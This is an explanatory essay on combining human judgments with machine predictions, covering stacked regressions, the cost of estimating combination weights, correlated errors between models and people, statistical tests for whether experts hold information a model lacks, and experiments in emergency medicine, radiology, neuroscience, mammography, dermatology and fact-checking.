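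A person needs no retraining, and her judgment counts as held out if she did not know the outcome when she made it. In the temperature example, the combiner can be a regression with a single coefficient, which estimates w. The coefficient is how many degrees the truth tends to lie above the model's forecast for each degree that the person's forecast lies above it.

The model's predictions must also be for cases it was not trained on, because its error on memorized cases is zero and the formula would give the person a weight of zero however much she knows. A language model's training text may report the outcomes, so the safest cases are ones whose outcomes became known only after that text was collected.

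In 1996 Leo Breiman turned Wolpert's idea into a method called *stacked regressions*, which combines predictions in a weighted sum. The weights are fitted by least squares to held-out predictions and cannot be negative. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 1999) reports that this restriction was crucial to beating the best single predictor. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) proves that a variant of the method beats the best single predictor when the predictors are linear regressions, each using all the variables of the one before and at least three more. The gains are larger when the data are noisier.

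### The cost of estimating weights

A ban on negative weights can improve results, even though it discards information, because estimated weights are themselves uncertain. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show what this uncertainty costs. If the estimate of w is independent of the new forecasts, its variance multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two forecasts is added to the combination's squared error. For the one-coefficient regression on n cases, the extra error is about V*/n. The combination therefore beats the model alone, on average, only when n is larger than about

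σh²(1 − ρ²) / (σm − ρσh)².

For the 1-degree model, this comes to 11 cases. For the half-degree model, it is 12 cases if the correlation is 0.5, but 384 if the correlation is 0.2, because the potential gain is so small.

Fixed weights avoid this problem. Forecasters have often found that a simple average beats a combination with estimated "optimal" weights, the puzzle in the title of Claeskens and colleagues' paper. But a simple average suits predictors of similar accuracy. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites the standard result that an average's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus a term for their disagreement. For the 1-degree model and the 2-degree person, the average's squared error is 2.5 − 1.05 = 1.45, worse than the model's 1. Even if their errors were unrelated, averaging would beat the model alone only if the person's errors were less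 than about 1.7 times as large as the model's.

Another shortcut weights each predictor by its accuracy and ignores the correlation between their errors. With the 1-degree model it works well, giving a squared error of 0.928, close to the minimum of 0.914. With the half-degree model and a correlation of 0.5, it gives the person a weight of 0.06 when the best weight is negative, so adding the human judgment raises squared error from 0.25 for the model alone to 0.29.

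Estimated weights are least stable when two predictors are about equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated. A small change in the data can then flip a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that estimation errors tend to be especially large when many forecasts are combined, as they would be if every rater had a separate weight. Forbidding negative weights limits this instability. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) links this constraint to shrinking the estimated covariances between errors before computing the weights.

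Zero is still an arbitrary lower limit on the weights. In simulations, Radchenko and colleagues found that it was rarely the best limit, and they recommend choosing the limit from data. The case for allowing negative weights is stronger when the person is much less accurate than the model, because the two are then far from the unstable region. With 100 cases, the weight of −0.077 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.03.

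### How similar are the errors of models and people?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

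Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, they too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

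Goel and colleagues also found that students trained on a weaker teacher's labels gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the teacher's, even after allowing for the gap in accuracy. They then looked at the questions that the teacher got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 42% of them right. Using a teacher's judgments as a training target can therefore pass on some of what only the teacher knew, but here it lost more than half.

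People and models make less similar mistakes than two models do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet's answer was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the raters' most common answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong.

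*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports even less overlap on 89 management research pitches. A pair of fine-tuned models was right on 63% of the pitches and a majority of experts on 42%, but on 13 pitches only the experts were right. These counts imply an error correlation of about 0.03, though 89 pitches are too few to estimate it precisely. Byun and Wilder, however, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

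The correlation also depends on how people work. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw a list of candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences may have contributed. Still, if human judgments will serve as inputs, this is a good reason to collect them before people see the model's answer.

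Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested mixed groups of people and models. The task was to tell genuine news headlines from ones in which the researchers had swapped the demographic groups, for instance "men" for "women". The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model, of the GPT-4 generation, 61%. To measure overlap they used the Q-statistic:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc),

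where a is the number of headlines that two judges both get right, d the number they both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one of them gets right. Q averaged 0.86 among models, 0.39 among people and 0.55 within mixed groups. It usually runs higher than an ordinary correlation. The figures that Shi and colleagues report for people and Sonnet, for example, give a Q of about 0.70.

The groups of eight in the table below used the models with the best scores on a general-knowledge benchmark.

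| How the group combines its answers | Models only | Models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Stacking, one weight per member | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Separate weights for each type of headline | 75.2% | 81.3% |

Adding people improved the groups under every method, and helped most when the weights could vary with the type of headline. Some of the gain may have come from leaving out weaker models, since a group of eight models had to include some from further down the ranking.

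### What changes as models improve

If models keep growing more alike, a second model will add less and less to the first, and a person may be the better addition. But her contribution can still shrink as the model improves. Suppose her errors stay at 2 degrees and are unrelated to the model's. Combining the two lowers squared error by 20% when the model's errors are 1 degree, by 6% at half a degree and by 0.25% at a tenth of a degree. Her weight also becomes harder to learn, because the number of cases needed to break even with using the model alone rises from 4 to 16 to 400. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, deliberately left the strongest models out of their study of neuroscience predictions because people may have nothing to add to a vastly superior model.

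The correlation may change too. Goel and colleagues mention early evidence that image classifiers trained on more data make mistakes more like people's. If ρ stays above zero while the model's errors shrink, the person's best weight falls to zero and then turns negative, so their judgment would be useful mainly for detecting mistakes they share with the model. The percentage gain eventually approaches ρ², or 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

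These figures use one average error for all cases, which can hide the cases where a person helps most. In the example of sentences that cite scientific studies, suppose 1 in 20 of the studies has been retracted. On ordinary sentences, the model's error spread is 0.5 and the rater's is 2. On sentences citing a retracted study, the model's is 4 and the rater's is 1, because she knows about the retractions. Their errors are unrelated in both groups. A single weight for the rater lowers the average squared error from 1.04 to 0.82, while separate weights for the two kinds of sentence lower it to 0.27. The combiner can use separate weights only if its inputs identify the sentences that cite retracted studies. A rating alone does not identify them, so the rater would also have to report the retraction.

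## How can one find out whether people know something the model does not?

Since even a much less accurate person can improve a model's predictions, comparing their accuracy does not settle the question. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of two quantities. Leaving out the random noise in their version,

Y = X + U.

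Suppose Y is the sum of X and U, where X is always 10 or −10, U is always 1 or −1, and every combination is equally likely. An algorithm is given only X, so it predicts X. An expert sees both quantities but reasons crudely. She counts 1 for each positive quantity and −1 for each negative one, and predicts the total. The algorithm misses by 1 every time and the expert misses by 9. But X and the expert's prediction together determine Y exactly. For example, if X is 10 and the expert predicts 0, U must be −1, so Y must be 9.

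Another expert ignores U and predicts 1 or −1 according to the sign of X. Her predictions are off by 8 or 10, so her accuracy is almost the same as the other expert's, but her prediction adds no information beyond X. Real data do not include U, so nobody can check directly which kind of expert they have.

### Swapping judgments between cases that look alike

Alur and colleagues' test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to refute. Here it is that people add nothing to the inputs X. If H is the human judgment,

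Y ⊥ H | X,

which means that among cases with the same inputs, the judgment is statistically independent of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to E[Y | X, H] = E[Y | X], so the judgment could not improve even the best possible prediction from X.

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with the same inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. Add up the errors that the human judgments make on these cases.
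3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two judgments while leaving the outcomes in place. Add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits the one who later needs surgery and sends home the one who recovers. Swapping her decisions would make both of them wrong. If she had used only the records, with some random variation, she would have been just as likely to make the opposite decisions, so over many pairs swapping would help as often as it hurt. If swapping nearly always hurts, she must be using something outside the records. To test this, the decisions are shuffled many times, each time by swapping them in a random selection of pairs. The share of shuffles that do at least as well as her real decisions is the p-value, roughly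 the chance of doing this well by luck.

The procedure does not require a model of how the doctor thinks or a particular algorithm to compare her with. It can also test a specific model if X is that model's prediction and the paired cases have the same prediction.

### Emergency-room doctors

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for nine inputs, including blood pressure, hemoglobin and heart failure. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met at least one of these criteria.

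| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting every patient with a score above 1, in line with medical guidelines, would have been more accurate than the doctors' decisions and would have missed almost no additional serious cases. From this table alone, a hospital might conclude that it did not need the doctors.

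The swaps, however, suggest that the doctors knew something beyond the nine inputs. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who didn't. In only two pairs had they done the reverse. In the other 956, the decisions or the outcomes were the same for both patients, so swapping the decisions would not have changed the doctors' accuracy. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of a split this lopsided in their favor would be less than one in ten billion.

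So no algorithm using only these nine inputs could fully reproduce what the doctors knew. One likely source of their extra knowledge is medication. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them, but the score does not include them.

A tiny p-value is evidence that human signal exists, but it doesn't measure how much there is. The doctors admitted so many patients that their decisions rarely distinguished between two similar ones. The outcome is also a problem, because only a patient in the hospital can get urgent treatment there, so admission might itself make a "bad outcome" more likely. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters little here, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on treatment, and because patients who were wrongly sent home tend to come back. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that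 the test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

### Cases that no model can tell apart

Matching identical cases soon leaves too little data in each group. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up on the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of them into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. That is enough to show that doctors add something on average, but not to find out which patients most need a doctor's opinion. When the inputs are X-rays or documents, almost no two cases match.

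Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the requirement. Instead of identical cases, they look for groups of cases that are *algorithmically indistinguishable*, meaning that no model in some chosen class can usefully tell them apart. The class might be every decision tree up to a certain size, or a handful of models that a hospital could buy. A group S is indistinguishable to within α if, for every model f in the class,

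|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. A group qualifies if, once a case is known to be in it, the models' predictions add almost no information about the case's outcome. The members of a group need not resemble one another.

A developer divides all the cases into such groups, then tries to predict outcomes within each group from the human judgment alone. If the covariance between judgment and outcome within a group is well away from zero, people are picking up something that the models miss. The simplest way to use that information is to fit a separate regression for each group, with the human judgment as the only input.

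This comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Let Y and H lie between 0 and 1, and let Var(Y) be the variance of the outcome within a group. Any model in the class has an average squared error of at least

Var(Y) − 2 Cov(f(X), Y) ≥ Var(Y) − 2α.

The best linear prediction from the human judgment has an average squared error of

Var(Y) − Cov(Y, H)² / Var(H) ≤ Var(Y) − 4 Cov(Y, H)²,

because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Together these give

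error using H + 4 Cov(Y, H)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α.

For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill, the models cannot distinguish them at all, and a doctor is right about 70% of both the ill and the healthy. The models' best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. The doctor's covariance with the outcome is 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. Predicting 70% when she thinks a patient is ill and 30% when she doesn't achieves exactly this improvement, lowering the error to 0.21. In a group where her judgment is uninformative, the regression gives it a weight of zero.

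The guarantee assumes that the groups are indistinguishable and that there is enough data to fit the regressions. Finding such groups is hard when the class of models is rich, but when the method works, it can greatly simplify decisions. For the bleeding patients, the 2024 follow-up used the class of decision trees with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits and needed only seven groups. The doctors' decisions still added information that no such tree could supply.

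### Chest X-rays

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also tested their method on diagnoses of atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and compared them with three radiologists on 500 new images. They treated the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Across all 500 images, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

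For 148 of the patients, nearly 30%, all eight models gave the same answer, that the lung had collapsed. Within this group the models therefore recognized every real case and no healthy lung. The radiologists did distinguish between the patients:

| Reader | Real cases recognized | Healthy lungs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
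| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

A system that sent cases to people only when the models disagreed would have left all of these patients to the models.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group. That is true by their measure, the correlation between verdict and correct answer, but a reader who always gives the same answer scores zero on it by definition. Counting correct diagnoses gives a less impressive result. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models diagnosed 106 patients correctly. Radiologists 1 and 3 each diagnosed 107 correctly, and radiologist 2 diagnosed 97. Referring these patients to a radiologist would therefore have added at most one correct diagnosis.

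The radiologists' readings are more useful as inputs than as verdicts. Patients had a collapsed lung 79% of the time when radiologist 1 saw one and 49% of the time when she didn't. Using these two probabilities instead of 72% for everyone lowers the squared error by about 8%, at least on the patients used to calculate them. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk is 49% instead of 72% might well order another test.

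The results were similar for two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and lung consolidation. There were too few data to tell for the remaining two, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. But the "correct" answers in all of these comparisons were also radiologists' judgments. If radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, one of them will predict the majority opinion of five others partly by sharing their errors. A follow-up scan would have been a better outcome label.

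### Would a richer model make the human judgment redundant?

The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-rays, so a better image model could in principle learn to detect whatever they noticed. Their advantage over these eight models was skill, not private information. Those models might also do better if they reported probabilities instead of only labels.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested a much larger class of models on a different task. People looked at photos of groups that had just attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The researchers considered every decision tree with up to five levels that used 33 features of the photos, such as the number of people and their ages. A predictor that no such tree could substantially improve was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human subjects. Yet the human guesses still helped to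 predict success among photos that the predictor scored similarly. So none of these infinitely many trees could replace the people, though a model that looks at the photos themselves might.

A larger class of models generally leaves smaller indistinguishable groups. If the class contains every possible function of the inputs, a group can contain only cases with the same best possible prediction, and the question becomes the one the swap test addresses. The emergency-room result is therefore stronger than the X-ray result in one way, because it holds for every model restricted to the nine inputs. But a system that also received the doctor's notes, or patients' answers about their medication, would have other inputs, so the result does not apply to it. No test on existing data can show that people have information that no future model could have.

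A negative result is also hard to interpret. The sample may be too small, as it nearly was when Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs of bleeding patients. Swaps raised the error in five pairs and lowered it in one, for a p-value of 0.061. People may also have private information but use it badly. In a report by DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, Dr. Brat says that adding surgeons' intuition to a surgical risk calculator did not improve its predictions. He says surgeons take in a lot that the calculator does not, but have no explicit way to weight it.

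### Asking for an adjustment

How much private information people's answers contain depends on the question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two ways of asking. A *direct forecast* is the person's own prediction of the outcome. A *private information adjustment* is how much the person thinks the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it does not use. Either answer then goes into a prediction algorithm as an input.

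A simple model shows why the question matters. Take the length of an operation, the setting in which *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes the method. An algorithm forecasts m minutes from the hospital's records. The surgeon knows something about this patient that will add z minutes, so the operation will take m + z. She makes a random error u in judging the recorded information and a random error v in judging her private information. Her possible answers are

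direct forecast = m + z + u + v,

adjustment = z + v.

The combiner knows m and can subtract it from the direct forecast, but that still leaves z + u + v. The error u comes entirely from the surgeon redoing work the algorithm had already done.

Suppose the private information typically changes the length of an operation by 20 minutes, while u is typically 30 minutes and v 10, and the three are unrelated and average zero. The surgeon's own forecast is then typically off by about 32 minutes and the algorithm's by 20. Combining the algorithm's forecast with her direct forecast, given the right weight, reduces its typical error to 17 minutes, while combining it with her adjustment, also given the right weight, reduces the error to 9.

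If u were zero, asking for a direct forecast would work as well as asking for an adjustment. A consistent misreading of the records also does no harm, because the combiner can learn to subtract it. If v rises from 10 to 30 minutes, the adjustment's advantage nearly disappears, with typical misses of 18 minutes for the direct forecast and 17 for the adjustment. Asking for an adjustment cannot help a surgeon who is bad at judging her private information, which may be why surgeons' intuition added nothing to the risk calculator.

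Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove the same pattern in their own models. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with forecasters' random error in using public information, shrinks with their random error in using private information, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. The three researchers' experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

The method requires people to know what information the algorithm already uses. If a surgeon adds 15 minutes for a patient's weight without knowing that the algorithm has already done so, the estimate includes the adjustment for weight twice.

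### One weight for every case

Many organizations let people adjust the algorithm's forecasts themselves instead of using a combiner. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) find that people tend to do this badly. They take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with about the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting*.

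Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows of a promotion that will add 40 units for one of them, so she forecasts 140. She has no extra information about the other, but misreads its sales history and forecasts 80. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's for each product, she submits 120 and 90. If the algorithm was right apart from the promotion, the true figures are 140 and 100. She relied on the algorithm too much for the promoted product, where she had information it lacked, and too little for the other.

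In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. Averaging their own forecasts with the algorithm's, known as naïve advice weighting, increased their error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, showing people which data the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. The researchers then tried to stop people from averaging and had them depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, which reduced error by 34%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a closely related mistake, correlation neglect, in which people overlook how much their own information overlaps with the AI's.

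This is a strong reason to learn the weights from past outcomes instead of leaving them to the person. But stacking does not fix the problem if it also learns a single weight for her direct forecasts. In the sales example, the best single weight is 0.8, which gives forecasts of 132 and 84. These are better overall than an equal average, but worse for the product she knew nothing special about. If the manager instead reports adjustments of +40 and 0, a single weight of 1 gives the right answer for both products. Her adjustments already show where she has something to add, so the combiner does not have to estimate this.

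Learned weights need updating whenever the algorithm changes. If the company gives the algorithm its promotion calendar and the manager keeps adding 40 units for promotions, a combiner with the old weight will count every promotion twice.

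## What do experiments show when people are combined with more accurate models?

Around 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used expert judgment as a training target by training formulas to reproduce clinicians' judgments. Around the same time, another psychologist, Hillel Einhorn, used doctors' judgments about biopsies as inputs to a formula that predicted survival.

### Two early experiments

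*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analyzed 29 clinical psychologists' judgments of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg measured their accuracy by the correlation between these ratings and the patients' recorded diagnoses, which were either psychotic or neurotic. The typical psychologist's correlation was 0.28.

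Goldberg then fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, using 11 questionnaire scores as inputs and no diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 regressions predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on, and the typical correlation rose to 0.31. When he built each model from only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

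An equation that Goldberg took from earlier research on judgment explains the result:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²),

model's accuracy = G × Re.

Re is the highest correlation with the diagnoses that any linear formula could reach on these cases, which was 0.46. G is the correlation between the model's predictions and those of the best linear formula, and it averaged 0.68. Rs measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the model, and it averaged 0.77. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from the model tend to be in the right direction, and it averaged 0.08.

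The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency lowers this to 0.24 (0.31 × 0.77), and the departures from the model add about 0.05, which brings the total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. So the model removed departures that were mostly noise but contained a little real insight.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed much of the noise and kept the insight. The average reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model trained on it. A simple formula based on the diagnoses themselves reached 0.44, higher than any of the 29 psychologists. As in the least-squares calculation, training on human judgments removed random error but kept the errors that the judges shared. The experiment could not reveal any loss of private information, because the psychologists had no information that the formulas lacked.

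Einhorn's 1972 study covered 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom eventually died. According to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, expert doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations had the wrong sign. But a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

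The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because they were rating severity while the regression was trained on actual survival times. Still, a formula trained to reproduce their overall ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, even though the doctors had noticed things in the biopsies that were relevant to it. *Making decisions from an interview* reports a similar pattern in a large database of structured interviews, where a formula combining interviewers' ratings of separate qualities was more accurate than their overall judgments.

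### Predicting neuroscience results

Einhorn's formula needed doctors because it couldn't analyze biopsies directly, but a modern model can usually analyze the case itself. Yáñez and colleagues tested whether experts could still contribute when language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than the experts did.

Each question paired a published abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the results, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. The researchers asked 171 neuroscience experts to choose the version they thought was real and mark their confidence on a slider, which produced 503 usable judgments on 100 questions. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The researchers counted the version with the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, as the model's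 answer and the size of the difference as its confidence. The experts were right about 70% of the time, and the models did better.

The combiner was a logistic regression. For one expert and one model, it computes

P(first version is real) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b_H x_H + b_M x_M)).

Here x_H is the expert's confidence, positive if she chose the first version and negative if she chose the second, and x_M is the same for the model. For each test question, the researchers learned the weights a, b_H and b_M from the other 99 questions, whose answers were known.

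Adding a person raised the accuracy of all seven possible teams of one, two or three models drawn from a set of three. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted every answer equally, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

A simple calculation shows why confidence matters. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and an expert 70%, with independent errors. If they disagree and nothing else is known, the model's accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1 for its answer, and the expert's accuracy gives odds of 7 to 3 for the other. Dividing the first by the second leaves odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favor of the model. The model's answer is therefore always the best choice, and the expert's judgment can change the stated probability but not the decision.

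Taking an expert's confidence into account can change the decision. The experts were right 63% of the time when their confidence was in the bottom third of the slider, and 82% of the time when it was in the top third. Suppose the model favors the first version with only 60% confidence, and an expert whose confidence is in the top third chooses the second. The model's odds are 1.5 to 1 for the first version, and the expert's are about 4.5 to 1 for the second. Combining them gives a 75% chance that the expert is right, even though the expert is less accurate than the model overall.

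The improvement is consistent, but the seven comparisons are not fully independent because they all reuse the same three models and 503 human judgments. The researchers also deliberately kept the gap between people and models fairly small. They left out stronger models, and they used only the questions written by GPT-4 because the models' lead was larger on those written by neuroscientists. Models in 2026 are far better than Llama 2, so the same experts would probably add less to them.

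### Recognizing distorted images

The combiner simplifies a method from *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022). The study used 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as chairs, boats and bears, distorted by visual noise. A group of 145 people sorted the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images. The researchers' statistical model estimates the correlation between a person's confidence and a classifier's confidence from the data. Combinations of people and classifiers were more accurate than either alone.

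Yáñez and colleagues reanalyzed these data with their simpler combiner. People were more accurate than the classifiers when the distortion was mild, but less accurate than most of them when it was severe. Even then, adding a person to one or two classifiers always improved accuracy.

Removing confidence made no significant difference to the mixed teams in this task, which seems to contradict the neuroscience result. One possible reason is the number of categories. If people are better at recognizing bears and a classifier is better at recognizing boats, a combiner can learn whom to trust from the answers themselves. In the neuroscience task, the two versions of an abstract were in arbitrary order, so the combiner couldn't learn whom to trust from whether the answer was the first or the second.

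The two experiments also differ in what people could contribute. The viewers had human vision, which fails on different images than a classifier does. The neuroscientists read the same text as a model trained on far more of the literature than they had read. In both experiments, people had no information that was missing from the models' inputs, so the combiner was using differences in skill.

### Mammograms and skin lesions

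*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test of stacking, in breast cancer screening. In an open competition, 126 teams built algorithms to detect cancer. The organizers combined the eight best using a logistic regression trained on about 101,000 examinations from a health system in Washington State. They then trained a second regression that also included the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 for calling the woman back for more tests and 0 for not.

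The table gives the share of women without cancer whom each method correctly cleared. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists, which was 85.9% in Washington and 77.1% for the first reader in Sweden.

| Method | Washington | Sweden, first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Eight algorithms combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
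| Radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight algorithms and radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

The algorithms in this experiment were less accurate than the radiologists, but the same mathematics applies when people are the less accurate ones. The algorithms alone would have sent far more healthy women for unnecessary tests than the radiologists did, yet adding them to the radiologists' judgments cut false alarms by about a sixth in Washington and by more than half in Sweden. The Swedish result is especially useful because the researchers had trained the regression only on American data.

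Swedish screening normally uses two radiologists, who agree on a decision. Together they caught 83.9% of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of the other women. Combining their joint decision with the algorithms slightly lowered the share of women correctly cleared, to 98.1%. Schaffter and colleagues attribute this to the regression applying the weight it had learned for one radiologist's decision to the more reliable decision of two. They expect a regression trained on joint decisions to do better.

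The outcome labels came from biopsies within a year of the screening, so they are more than another radiologist's opinion. But they still depend partly on the radiologists, because calling a woman back can lead to a biopsy. If a radiologist missed a slow-growing tumor and nobody found it within the year, her reading was scored as correct and an algorithm that detected the tumor was scored as wrong. This would make the radiologists look somewhat more accurate than they were.

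In one study of skin cancer, the model was much more accurate than the people. Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence*, asked 112 dermatologists at 13 German university hospitals to sort 300 skin lesions into five categories. Biopsies had established the correct answers. A neural network trained on 11,444 images was right on 81.6% of the lesions, and the dermatologists were right on 42.9%. The researchers combined the two sets of diagnoses, taking into account how certain each was, using *gradient boosting*, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. The combination was right on 83.0%.

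The combination's improvement amounts to about four lesions in 300, which could easily be luck. The combination was also better at separating malignant from benign lesions, catching 89% of the malignant ones and correctly clearing 84% of the benign ones. With its threshold set to catch the same 89%, the network alone cleared 81.5%. These gains are small for a combination that used so many specialists' opinions, but the specialists did help, even though they were right about half as often as the network.

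The accuracy figures show why there was little more to gain. If the dermatologists' errors had been unrelated to the network's, only the dermatologist would have been right on about 8% of the lesions (0.429 × 0.184), and only the network on 47%. The network would therefore have been right in about six of every seven cases where only one of them was, so a combiner given only their diagnoses would usually have followed the network.

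A dermatologist would have to identify the disagreements in which the network is wrong to improve the decision, either through well-calibrated confidence or by reporting information the network lacks. The second is harder when working from images because the dermatologist has never met the patient.

### Showing people evidence or verdicts

In the experiments so far, people made their judgments without the model's help. Jain and colleagues also tested whether their AI fact-checker could make the people working with it more accurate.

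Sending the 280 least certain sentences to the crowd had raised accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers. On those 280, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so it was far from obvious that the AI's advice could help people with them.

The researchers recruited ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

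| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations made raters more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, because they adopted many of its mistakes. Their ratings then lost much of the human signal that had made these sentences worth sending to people.

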